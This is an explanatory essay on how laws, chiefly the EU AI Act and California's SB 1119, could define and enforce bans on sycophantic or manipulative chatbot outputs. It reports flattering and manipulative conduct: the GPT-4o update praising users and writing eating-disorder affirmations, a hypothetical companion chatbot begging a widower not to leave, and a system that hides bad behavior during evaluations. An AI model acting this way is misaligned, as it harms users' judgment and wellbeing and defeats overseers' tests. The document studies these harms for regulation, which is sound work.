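# Drafting enforceable legal standards against flattering or manipulative chatbot outputs

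## What flattering and manipulative outputs are, and what a rule must specify

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT often agree with users, praise their work and take their side, even when the facts don't support doing so. Researchers call this sycophancy. A chatbot can also steer a user through guilt, pressure or concealment, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by manipulation. Legislators in the European Union and several US states have passed or proposed bans on such behavior. These bans are all difficult to apply because words like "flattery" and "manipulative" describe conduct between people, and someone must decide whether they fit a software output when a fine or lawsuit depends on it. If two competent auditors read the same transcripts and disagree about which ones break the law, the operator (the person or company that makes the chatbot available) cannot tell how to comply,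 and a regulator cannot count on winning a case.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a statistical system that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next and then adjust to make its replies useful. It generates each reply anew, usually with an element of chance, so the same question can get a frank answer one time and a flattering one another time.

### What the words mean

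Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Suppose a man writes that he feels well and intends to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets, and the chatbot replies that nobody knows his body better than he does. This reply is warm but sycophantic, because it doesn't tell him that he may feel well because of the tablets and should talk to his doctor before stopping. An empathetic reply would acknowledge that daily tablets are a nuisance, then tell him both things.

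Flattery is a form of sycophancy in which praise is insincere or out of proportion. For example, a chatbot flatters a user when it calls their competent but unremarkable short story a masterpiece that publishers will fight over. Honest praise might single out the dialogue and mention that the ending is rushed. Insincerity is hard to establish in a chatbot because it means saying what one does not believe, and there is no agreed way to show what a chatbot believes, if it believes anything. In practice, an auditor can judge only whether the praise is proportionate.

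Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or subverting their judgment. For example, when a woman asks to cancel her subscription, a chatbot might reply that it thought they were friends and will be all alone without her. Telling her truthfully that cancelling deletes her saved conversations would instead be persuasion by reasons, because she can check the claim and decide how much it matters to her.

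The categories overlap only partly. The guilt trip over the subscription contains no flattery, and a chatbot that gives in to a user who disputes correct arithmetic is sycophantic but isn't steering the user toward anything.

Each definition also requires the auditor to supply a baseline. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, because a chatbot ought to agree with a user who is right. They therefore classify the user's claim before grading the reply, using categories such as valid, refuted, contested among experts, a matter of values, and impossible to check. This is easy enough for a claim about blood-pressure tablets. But when a user asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister, two careful graders may disagree about how to classify her claim before reading the chatbot's reply.

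### How training on approval rewards agreement

Developers usually shape a chatbot's manner in a late stage of training, by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If people choose the agreeable reply slightly more often than its accuracy warrants, the reward model treats agreement as a sign of quality, and training pushes the chatbot toward agreement even if nobody at the company wants flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the result as an "agreement is good" heuristic.

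Early evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which used a language model to label the features of replies in human preference data and then tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, later found that the preference for agreement varied across datasets. In a dataset of crowdworkers' choices released by Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, an open site where users compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement occurred in cases where agreement was warranted.

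The preference for validating replies also depended heavily on whom the researchers asked. When a user made an unsound moral or interpersonal claim, Arena voters still favored the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it.

A weak preference can still matter once a model is trained to satisfy it, but human approval is not the only source of the problem. Many developers now use a judge model, an AI model that scores another's outputs against written criteria. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than with criteria that played those values down. They had picked values likely to produce the effect, so the result shows that judge criteria can cause the problem, but not how often they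 do. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, about 7 points on average across 14 models, without further training. A law aimed only at training on human feedback would not cover either cause.

Commercial interest can push in the same direction. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on children and companion chatbots (conversational systems able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many sessions), cites Stanford computer scientists who found that people trusted sycophantic systems more and wanted to keep using them. The scientists describe "perverse incentives", in which the feature that causes harm also drives engagement. If a company chooses between two candidate models partly by how much people use them, and people use the flattering one more, the company can end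 up releasing that model without any executive ordering flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated model uncritically praised virtually any idea a user put forward and even supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

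OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

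The most relevant fact for a drafter is that none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. The new model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the user trial and launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

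Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave, contains an entire section against sycophancy. The update still went out to everyone because no one had turned that prohibition into a test that could stop a release.

### Accounts of manipulation, and what a prosecutor would have to prove

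Philosophers have argued about manipulation for decades without agreeing on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) covers a wide range of accounts. Legal drafters mostly use the ideas of hidden influence, bypassed reason and exploited weakness, and a prosecutor would need different evidence for each.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Under a rule based on this definition, a prosecutor would need evidence of what users understood at the time and what an ordinary user could have found out. Chatbot flattery fits the definition poorly because the user sees the compliment, though not why the system produced it. An operator could answer that it had published a warning about sycophancy, which might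 well defeat the charge. Critics of this account point out that nagging and guilt trips are not hidden either, so a chatbot that pleads with a departing subscriber might escape the rule altogether.

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, puts the idea of bypassed reason in a form that suits lawyers. It calls a statement manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. An auditor can therefore start from the transcript and need not reconstruct what the user was thinking. But the definition's scope depends on how "sufficiently" is read. If only influences like subliminal messages count, it covers almost nothing a chatbot does, while a loose reading covers graphic health warnings and dressing up for a job interview. A prosecutor would have to persuade the court where the line falls and then prove that the output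 crossed it.

Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that a manipulator influences someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. To prove the latter, a prosecutor would have to show that the user was, for example, lonely or very young, and that the output played on that. Chat logs could help a good deal, since users tell chatbots such things directly. But a weakness is "supposed" only if someone supposes it, which again raises the question of what the manipulator was thinking.

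Deception needs to be distinguished from manipulation because statutes often name the two together. *Regulating AI* (Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, 2023), a commentary on a draft of the EU's AI Act, follows the philosopher Shlomo Cohen in holding that deception feeds false content into a person's judgment, while manipulation distorts how that judgment works. On this view, telling a weak writer that his story is brilliant is deception. Telling him so every evening until he no longer shows his drafts to anyone else looks more like manipulation, though no single message would prove it.

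Cohen now doubts that manipulation can be defined. His 2025 book treats it as a cluster of features, none of them necessary, with no clear boundary. If he is right, auditors will agree on flagrant cases but keep disagreeing about less clear ones, however carefully the legislature drafts the rule. Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, warns of "a serious risk of vagueness" in any general legal right and would begin by prohibiting the most egregious specific practices. That seems the better approach for consistent enforcement, though milder or newer forms of manipulation would stay legal for a while.

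### The parts of an enforceable rule

A definition is only one component of a law. The table lists the others, with examples from the June 2026 draft of California's SB 1119.

| Part | What the drafter has to settle | SB 1119, June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Which outputs or design choices break the law | "Excessively sycophantic" responses to children, among other listed outputs |
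| State of mind | Whether the operator must have intended the conduct, known of it or merely been careless | Purpose not essential: the "effect" of optimizing engagement is enough. Intentional violations cost more |
| Effect on the user | Whether someone's judgment must actually suffer, or only be likely to | A likely and substantial impairment of autonomy, decision-making or choice |
| Harm | Whether injury must follow, and of what kind | Actual harm for private suits, with no such condition on public prosecutors |
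| Covered product and person | Which systems and which users fall under the law | Companion chatbots and child users, with exemptions for some campus and workplace tools |
| Degree of care | Whether the outcome must never occur, or the operator must take reasonable measures | Measures that "prevent" the listed outputs, and reasonable mitigation of child safety risks generally |
| Proof | What evidence shows a breach, and who gathers it | Documented risk assessments and annual independent audits |
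| Remedy | What follows from a breach | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, plus damages and injunctions |

Dropping the requirements to prove intent and harm makes a case much easier to bring, but separating guilty operators from innocent ones then depends almost entirely on the word for the forbidden conduct. Small choices of wording also matter more than they seem to. Under the draft, validation counts as sycophantic only if its primary purpose or effect is to optimize engagement. OpenAI traced the GPT-4o failure partly to thumbs-up ratings, and its lawyers could argue that these measure approval rather than engagement.

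Which chatbots and users a rule should cover is just as open to dispute. Drawing on interviews by the research institute Data & Society, Oduro (2026) reports in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* that people turn to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and that chatbots can reinforce detachment from reality at any age. She wants limits on dependency-forming design to protect adults too. The interviewees mostly knew that they were not talking to a human, so she doubts that mandatory "this is an AI" notices do much good.

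### Rules, standards and a system without provable intent

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive no faster than is reasonable is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. California already has a rule that companion chatbots must, by default, remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Anyone can check compliance by timing the reminders. The phrase "excessively sycophantic" sets a standard, because a court would have to decide what counts as excessive.

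The scale of chatbot use favors rules, because the cost of careful drafting is spread over an enormous number of conversations. But chatbots also change quickly, which favors standards. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, so a rule that fit the model at one point might have missed its faults a few months later.

If a rule bans particular phrases, a language model can produce the same flattery in other words. If it bans every flattering output, an operator with millions of users will almost certainly break it every day, however careful the operator is. A usable rule probably has to limit how often the behavior may occur over a stated set of conversations, and someone then has to choose those conversations.

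Standards are difficult to apply here because courts often interpret them by asking what the defendant meant, and there may be no one who meant anything by a chatbot's sentence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes a definition of intent for software, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and stood to benefit. The authors concede that some of these criteria are hard to establish without access to what the system is optimizing, which an outside prosecutor will rarely have.

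In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law should not depend on whether a program has intentions. Courts can presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does, or they can hold the people who design and deploy it to a standard of reasonable care, whatever anyone intended. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly suggests replacing intent with foreseeability of harm, as in negligence. Some philosophers have independently reached similar views. Michael Klenk, for example, argues that manipulation involves disregarding whether one's influence gives people reasons, which a developer can do without wanting to mislead anyone. Ayres and Balkin acknowledge that the law often requires a guilty mind so that fear of liability doesn't deter people from lawful speech. They reply that a program cannot feel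 that fear, but its operator can, and the objection comes up again in the constitutional cases.

The GPT-4o update shows why this choice matters. A prosecutor who had to prove intent would probably lose, since OpenAI has said that the effects were unintended and nothing in its account suggests otherwise. A prosecutor who had to prove a lack of reasonable care could cite the testers' remarks, the missing evaluation, a Model Spec showing that the company knew of the risk, and the decision to launch anyway. Most of that evidence comes from OpenAI's candid post, which a company that expected to be sued might not have written. The court would still have to decide whether a careful developer in April 2025 would have tested for sycophancy before a release. OpenAI could argue that one would not have, but that defense is weaker for every later launch, because the company promised in the same post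 to add such tests and let them block a release.

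## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI, element by element

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 5 lists the practices it bans outright, and the first two deal with manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques on anyone. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Neither provision mentions flattery. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

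Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025. That same week, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained how it interprets them in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the bans authoritatively. Violations of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, so the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

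Under Article 5(1)(a), an authority has to prove four things: that a company placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it; that the system deployed a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique; that the technique had the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior; and that the distorted behavior caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The ban applies only if all four elements are present and a plausible causal link runs from the technique through the distortion to the harm.

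An invented case shows how the elements work. A man in his fifties has lived alone since his wife died last year. He pays for a companion chatbot, talks to it most evenings and has told it about her death. Whenever he says good night or mentions that he may spend the weekend at his brother's, the chatbot says it will be frightened without him and begs him to stay. It learned to do this without anyone at the company writing those lines, because the company rewarded it in training for longer conversations and begging turned out to lengthen them.

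The company clearly meets the "placing on the market" element. It developed the app and offers it to people in the EU, which makes it a "provider" under the Act. The ban also applies to "deployers", which include businesses that use an AI system under their own authority.

### The technique

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness. The European Commission's examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice and voices masked by other sounds. The chatbot's plea isn't subliminal, because the widower reads every word of it.

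"Purposefully manipulative" fits better. The Act doesn't define the phrase, and the Commission applies it to techniques that are "designed or objectively aim to influence, alter, or control" behavior in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. Such techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. A chatbot begging a bereaved man not to leave seems a fair example. He can see what the chatbot is doing, but the manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, extends the ban to people who notice the influence and still cannot control or resist it.

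According to the European Commission, the company cannot defend itself by saying it never meant the chatbot to beg, because the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn to manipulate from training data that contains a lot of manipulation, or because manipulating people can earn it high scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Commission supports the point about training data by citing *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, the paper that proposed a definition of intent for software.

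The Commission then adds a potentially important exception. A system does not count as deploying a purposefully manipulative technique if the manipulative behavior is "merely incidental" and the company has taken appropriate measures against significant harms that are reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't say how often a behavior can occur before it stops being incidental. Suppose the chatbot begs in 2% of goodbyes. Applying the guidelines in good faith, one auditor could call that incidental, while another could object that across a million users it happens thousands of times a day.

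Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behavior in a way that undermines their autonomy. The chatbot's claim that it will be frightened is presumably false. But the app displays a notice telling the widower that he is talking to an AI, as the Act has required since August 2026. The European Commission treats such notices as reducing the risk of deception, though it concedes in a footnote that people may sometimes be deceived despite them. The pleading chatbot could therefore still be challenged as deceptive, but that argument is weaker than the manipulation argument.

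The Commission's own examples of deception are starker. In one, a chatbot imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. In another, a system learns to detect evaluations and suspends its bad behavior until they end. Enforcement that relies on test conversations alone could miss such a system.

Flattery would most naturally count as deception, because inflated praise gives users false information about their work. However, the Commission says a system may fall outside the ban if the false information it gives is incidental, as when language models "hallucinate" facts. This is most likely where the company has warned users of the system's limits, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health, education and elections. An operator could argue that excessive praise is a form of hallucination. The comparison seems weak if training rewarded the praise for pleasing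 people, because the errors would then consistently overrate users' work. The guidelines do not address this, and two auditors could easily disagree.

### The distorted decision

Material distortion means "appreciably impairing" someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission reads "appreciably" as a substantial reduction in that ability, which excludes minor influences. Its definition of an informed decision is more generous to users, because it requires them to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect their own behavior. Very few users of companion chatbots would meet that last requirement, since few could explain why the chatbot pleads when they try to leave.

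An authority can prove either an objective or an effect. The Commission's example of an objective is a chatbot designed to exploit users' emotional dependency in advertisements and push them toward seriously harmful purchases. It adds that the system itself may pursue a manipulative objective that nobody programmed. Its example of an effect is a well-being chatbot whose provider wants users to live healthily. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water, which could foreseeably cause a heart attack. The ban applies to that chatbot if the provider failed to take appropriate preventive measures, even if it did not intend this effect.

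The Commission borrows its method of proof from EU consumer law, specifically the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under the directive, an authority has to show that the practice was likely to affect the decision of an average consumer, whom the courts describe as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. It doesn't have to show that any consumer actually behaved differently, or that the practice would sway a particular percentage of people. The authority judges the typical reaction itself, ideally with help from behavioral research.

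For the AI Act, the European Commission adapts this benchmark to the average member of the group that the system targets. If a system tailors its influence to each user, an authority may instead consider a specific person. The choice could decide the widower's case, because an average user of companion chatbots might ignore the begging and go to bed, while the widower stays. Since the chatbot draws on what he has told it, an authority would have good grounds for judging the case from his point of view, but another authority could reasonably consider only the average user.

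The kind of decision also matters. If the widower meant to go to bed at eleven and stays until midnight, the effect is hard to distinguish from the minor influences that the Commission excludes, but the distortion is much easier to see if he repeatedly gives up weekends with his brother. The best evidence would compare what similar users did after a plea to stay with what they did after an ordinary goodbye. Usually, only the company would have the records needed for that comparison.

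The Commission's willingness to accept a likely distortion is open to challenge. Article 5(1)(a) applies the words "reasonably likely" to the harm, but it refers to "causing" people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. A company could therefore argue that an authority relying on effects alone must prove that real people made different decisions. The Commission replies that the Act is meant to complement the consumer directive and that authorities should apply the two consistently. That answer is reasonable, but it comes from a nonbinding document, and the usefulness of much of the evidence depends on whether the Court of Justice accepts it.

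### Significant harm

The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Act doesn't define "significant", so the European Commission suggests factors to weigh: how severe the harm is, how it accumulates, whether it lasts or can be reversed, how many people it affects and how intensely, and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't count as significant, but the harm from a chatbot that promotes self-harm or suicide does.

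This element narrows the ban considerably. The Commission considers a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Although influencing people below the level of awareness is clearly manipulative, the Commission puts the chatbot outside the ban because the users' discomfort is temporary and their health improves.

The European Commission gives examples of both prohibited and lawful companion chatbots. The prohibited one, an example of psychological harm under the ban, uses humanlike features and emotional cues to make users emotionally dependent, which encourages addiction-like behavior and could lead to significant harm such as suicidal behavior. The lawful one also has a humanlike design and responds to emotion, which makes users more engaged. It is lawful as long as it does not otherwise manipulate people in a way that is reasonably likely to cause serious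 harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. The two apps differ in their effects on users but might produce very similar transcripts, so an auditor who has only the transcripts may be unable to tell them apart.

If the widower only occasionally stays up late, the effects are short-lived and reversible. If he has slept badly for six months and no longer visits his brother, the case for significant harm is much stronger, because frequent and lasting effects count for more. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly and is hard to measure, and it leaves severity to be assessed case by case.

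The company can also contest causation. The Commission asks whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate steps to avoid it. It excludes harm from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control, such as events in a user's personal life that make him depressed. The company will cite the death of the widower's wife as such a factor, but he told the chatbot about her, and a company that sells companionship can expect some of its customers to be grieving. The guidelines don't address whether a company counts as knowing what is in its own chat logs.

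Although the ban reads like a flat prohibition, it therefore depends partly on what a company could foresee and what precautions it took. A company would have a strong defense if it had tested for pleading, trained against it and watched for users in distress, even if the chatbot still begged now and then. It would not have that defense if it had done none of this. On these facts, the case against the pleading chatbot holds for the technique and probably for the distortion, but it fails on harm unless the authority can show lasting damage, or at least a reasonable likelihood of it.

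The same distinction would apply to the GPT-4o update's outputs. Overpraising a mediocre business idea is unlikely to cause significant harm unless the user stakes a lot of money on it. Writing affirmations of hunger for someone who appears to have an eating disorder comes close to the Commission's example of a chatbot that promotes self-harm.

### Age, disability and social or economic situation

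Under Article 5(1)(b), an authority has to show that the system exploited a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", and then prove material distortion and significant harm as before. It need not show that the system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It also need not prove that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that people in these groups already have less capacity to make such decisions and cannot protect themselves as other adults might.

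Loneliness falls outside the social and economic category, which covers people in extreme poverty, ethnic and religious minorities, and some temporary situations such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration. The Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely, so loneliness is not specific to a social or economic group. This exclusion makes companion chatbots harder to regulate, since loneliness is among the weaknesses they are best placed to exploit. An authority can still bring the widower's case under Article 5(1)(a), but it would have to prove more.

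If the widower has a long-term mental impairment, such as chronic depression, an authority could argue that he is vulnerable because of a disability. It would have to show that the chatbot exploited the impairment and not just his bereavement. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

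The case becomes much stronger if the user is a fourteen-year-old girl. The European Commission says children are particularly prone to forming attachments to AI systems. One of its examples is a humanlike system whose simulated emotional responses foster unhealthy attachment in children, manipulate how long they engage and distort their understanding of real relationships. The Commission recommends a precautionary approach where the risk to children is uncertain, because a risk that is acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children.

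Another example, the closest to flattery in the discussion of these two bans, is an AI toy that encourages children to climb furniture and handle sharp objects in return for digital rewards and "virtual praise". The praise is objectionable because it leads to danger, so a toy that merely told every child that their drawing was magnificent would be lawful under this test. The Commission also says that companies may legitimately pursue children's engagement if they respect the children's autonomy and safety and cause no significant harm. Two auditors would probably agree about the toy that encourages climbing, but they could easily disagree about a chatbot that praises a child for returning every day.

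### Objections to the test

Many of the effects people worry about from flattering chatbots are slow and mild. A user might become a little more certain of his opinions each month and a little less willing to hear his friends disagree. No single conversation does him significant harm, so a threshold of significant harm seems bound to miss this gradual change.

The reply to this objection is that harm can be cumulative. The European Commission lists cumulative effects among the factors that make harm significant, and it says that the timing of the harm does not matter for addiction-like behavior as long as the harm is reasonably likely. This answers the objection better in law than in practice. To prove cumulative harm, an authority would need many months of one person's conversations and some way to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in that person's life, and most mild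 cases would fail for lack of this evidence.

A different objection to the word "purposefully" is that it requires intent from a statistical system that may have none. *Manipulation and the AI Act* recommends a test of foreseeable harm instead. As the text stands, an authority that proves an unintended effect still has to show that the technique was purposefully manipulative. Defenders of the text can cite the words "or the effect", which seem to make intent unnecessary, but those words describe the distortion, while "purposefully" describes the technique. Recital 29 doesn't remove this requirement either, because it says that a provider need not intend to cause significant harm, and a company can intend to manipulate people without intending to hurt them.

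The argument therefore depends on the Commission's view that a technique can be purposeful if it "objectively" aims to manipulate. This view has some support in the text. If the ban required a human purpose, the words "or the effect" would add very little, because a company that manipulates people on purpose nearly always has the objective of changing their behavior. A company would answer that "purposefully" must mean something, and that the Commission itself favors a narrow interpretation. The Commission also treats deceptive techniques as a separate category to which "purposefully" does not apply, so an authority worried about proving purpose would be wise to plead deception as well wherever the chatbot has said something false.

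A ban on deception that covered only false statements would miss a good deal of sycophancy, because accurate outputs can be as harmful as false ones. Suppose a user asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. The chatbot truthfully tells him that the location is good, the chef is experienced and the friend is trustworthy, but never mentions that the user could lose everything.

Here the reply is fairly convincing. The European Commission's definition of deceptive techniques includes misleading information, and elsewhere in the guidelines it cites a 2013 judgment, *Trento Sviluppo*, for the principle that accurate information can mislead because of how it is presented. The restaurant advice could therefore count as deceptive. An auditor would still have to decide which omitted facts were important enough to make the answer misleading. The risk of losing one's savings clearly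 is, but more typical questions, such as those about a short story or a quarrel with a sister, have no comparable list of facts that an honest answer must include.

### Consumer and platform law for milder conduct

An operator that avoids Article 5 because nobody suffered significant harm may still have violated the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading and aggressive practices by traders toward consumers. The directive does not require significant harm, only that the practice be likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. If the widower tries to cancel his subscription and the chatbot begs him not to, an authority could plausibly treat the plea as an aggressive practice.

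The directive also takes account of circumstances that Article 5(1)(b) leaves out. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, notes that one factor in judging aggressive practices is a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Bereavement fits that description well. The company would reply that an observant and circumspect average consumer does not keep paying for an app merely because the app asks. An authority could cite the 2024 *Compass Banca* judgment, in which the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions.

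The directive's main limit is that it protects only economic behavior. It is easiest to apply when a chatbot interferes with a purchase or a cancellation, and harder when a free chatbot talks someone out of seeing his brother. The AI Act covers behavior of every kind, but only where the harm is significant, so mild manipulation outside commerce can fall outside both laws.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, known as dark patterns. It binds only online platforms, and it excludes practices that the consumer directive or EU data protection law already covers. It is doubtful that a chatbot counts as a platform. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the Act's application to AI agents as uncertain, and reports that Italy's communications and competition authorities disagree about it. An authority would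 also have to show that a sentence generated in reply to a user is part of an "interface", a word that more naturally refers to buttons and menus.

On November 11, 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to close some of these gaps. It would replace the consumer directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would forbid traders to design or operate an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or likely to otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. The wording follows the Digital Services Act but extends it beyond platforms, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A new annex would list designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without a new act of the legislature. For widespread cross-border infringements, the Commission could impose fines of up to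 6% of worldwide turnover.

Article 10 sets no threshold of significant harm, and a company could break its first part without distorting any economic decision. The authority's whole case might then depend on the meaning of "manipulate". That makes the rule easier to invoke against the pleading chatbot but harder for two auditors to apply consistently. The list of banned designs could help if the Commission eventually used it to name conduct such as pleading with a user who tries to cancel.

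The table compares how the four laws would treat the plea, assuming the widower has lost some sleep and some weekends but suffered no lasting damage.

| Law | Who must comply | What an authority must show | The chatbot's plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | A listed technique, material distortion and significant harm | Probably lawful, because the harm is too slight |
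| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Traders dealing with consumers | A misleading or aggressive practice likely to affect a transactional decision | Probably unlawful if it discourages him from cancelling |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | An interface that deceives, manipulates or otherwise distorts users' choices | Uncertain, since a chatbot may not be a platform |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Any trader with an online interface | An interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise distort their economic behavior | Possibly unlawful, if generated text counts as part of the interface |

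The proposal also addresses addictive design. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), the Commission wants users to be able to switch off features such as endless scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the package but argues that it leaves too much responsibility with users. Her objection is especially strong for companion chatbots. A setting that turns off emotional pleas would help users who find them annoying, but those who need it most may be especially reluctant to use it.

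She also reports the Commission's estimate that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, which includes the value of lost time. The widower's late nights would count as a loss on that measure, although they would hardly count as significant harm under Article 5. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the text but think parts of it need clarification, and they leave open how well it would protect consumers who deal with AI agents. Parliament and the member states had not taken positions when the Commission published the proposal. The law would apply only a year after entering into force, so for now authorities must rely on the existing directive.

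The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which most chatbots run on. It treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk that developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce. The code mainly addresses strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers. It could prompt a developer to test how persuasive a model is before release, but it gives a regulator little help when a chatbot manipulates a single lonely user.

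### Enforcement and amendments by late 2026

Although the bans have applied since February 2025, the rules for enforcing them took effect only on August 2, 2026. The European Commission therefore had no practical experience to draw on when it published its first review of the prohibited practices, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), in May. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list. The Commission also examined 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025 and selected about 30% for closer analysis. Roughly two-thirds of those either fell under Article 5 or were serious enough to compare with the practices it bans. The incident reports were often too brief for the Commission to tell whether a ban applied.

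Several respondents to a public consultation raised companion and mental-health chatbots. The European Commission answered that the most harmful ones could fall under Article 5(1)(a) and (b), and it said much the same about dark patterns and addictive design. It also promised to monitor companion chatbots closely. This cautious position leaves operators with the February 2025 examples as their main guide to what is prohibited.

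Enforcement is split between national authorities and the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. Each member state had to designate its supervising authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 national contact points in March 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, moved many of the most important cases to the AI Office. With some exceptions, the office now has exclusive authority over systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and over systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT is in the first group because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and its models. A small company that builds a companion chatbot on another firm's model will usually answer to a national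 authority.

This split in enforcement could lead authorities to interpret the same words differently. National authorities can ask the AI Office to look into a system that the Office supervises, and it must tell them within four months whether it will act. For cases with cross-border implications, the Act also has a procedure for the Commission to decide whether a practice is prohibited. An authority acting alone against a companion chatbot that operates only in its own country has just the guidelines and discussions with its counterparts to keep its approach consistent with theirs.

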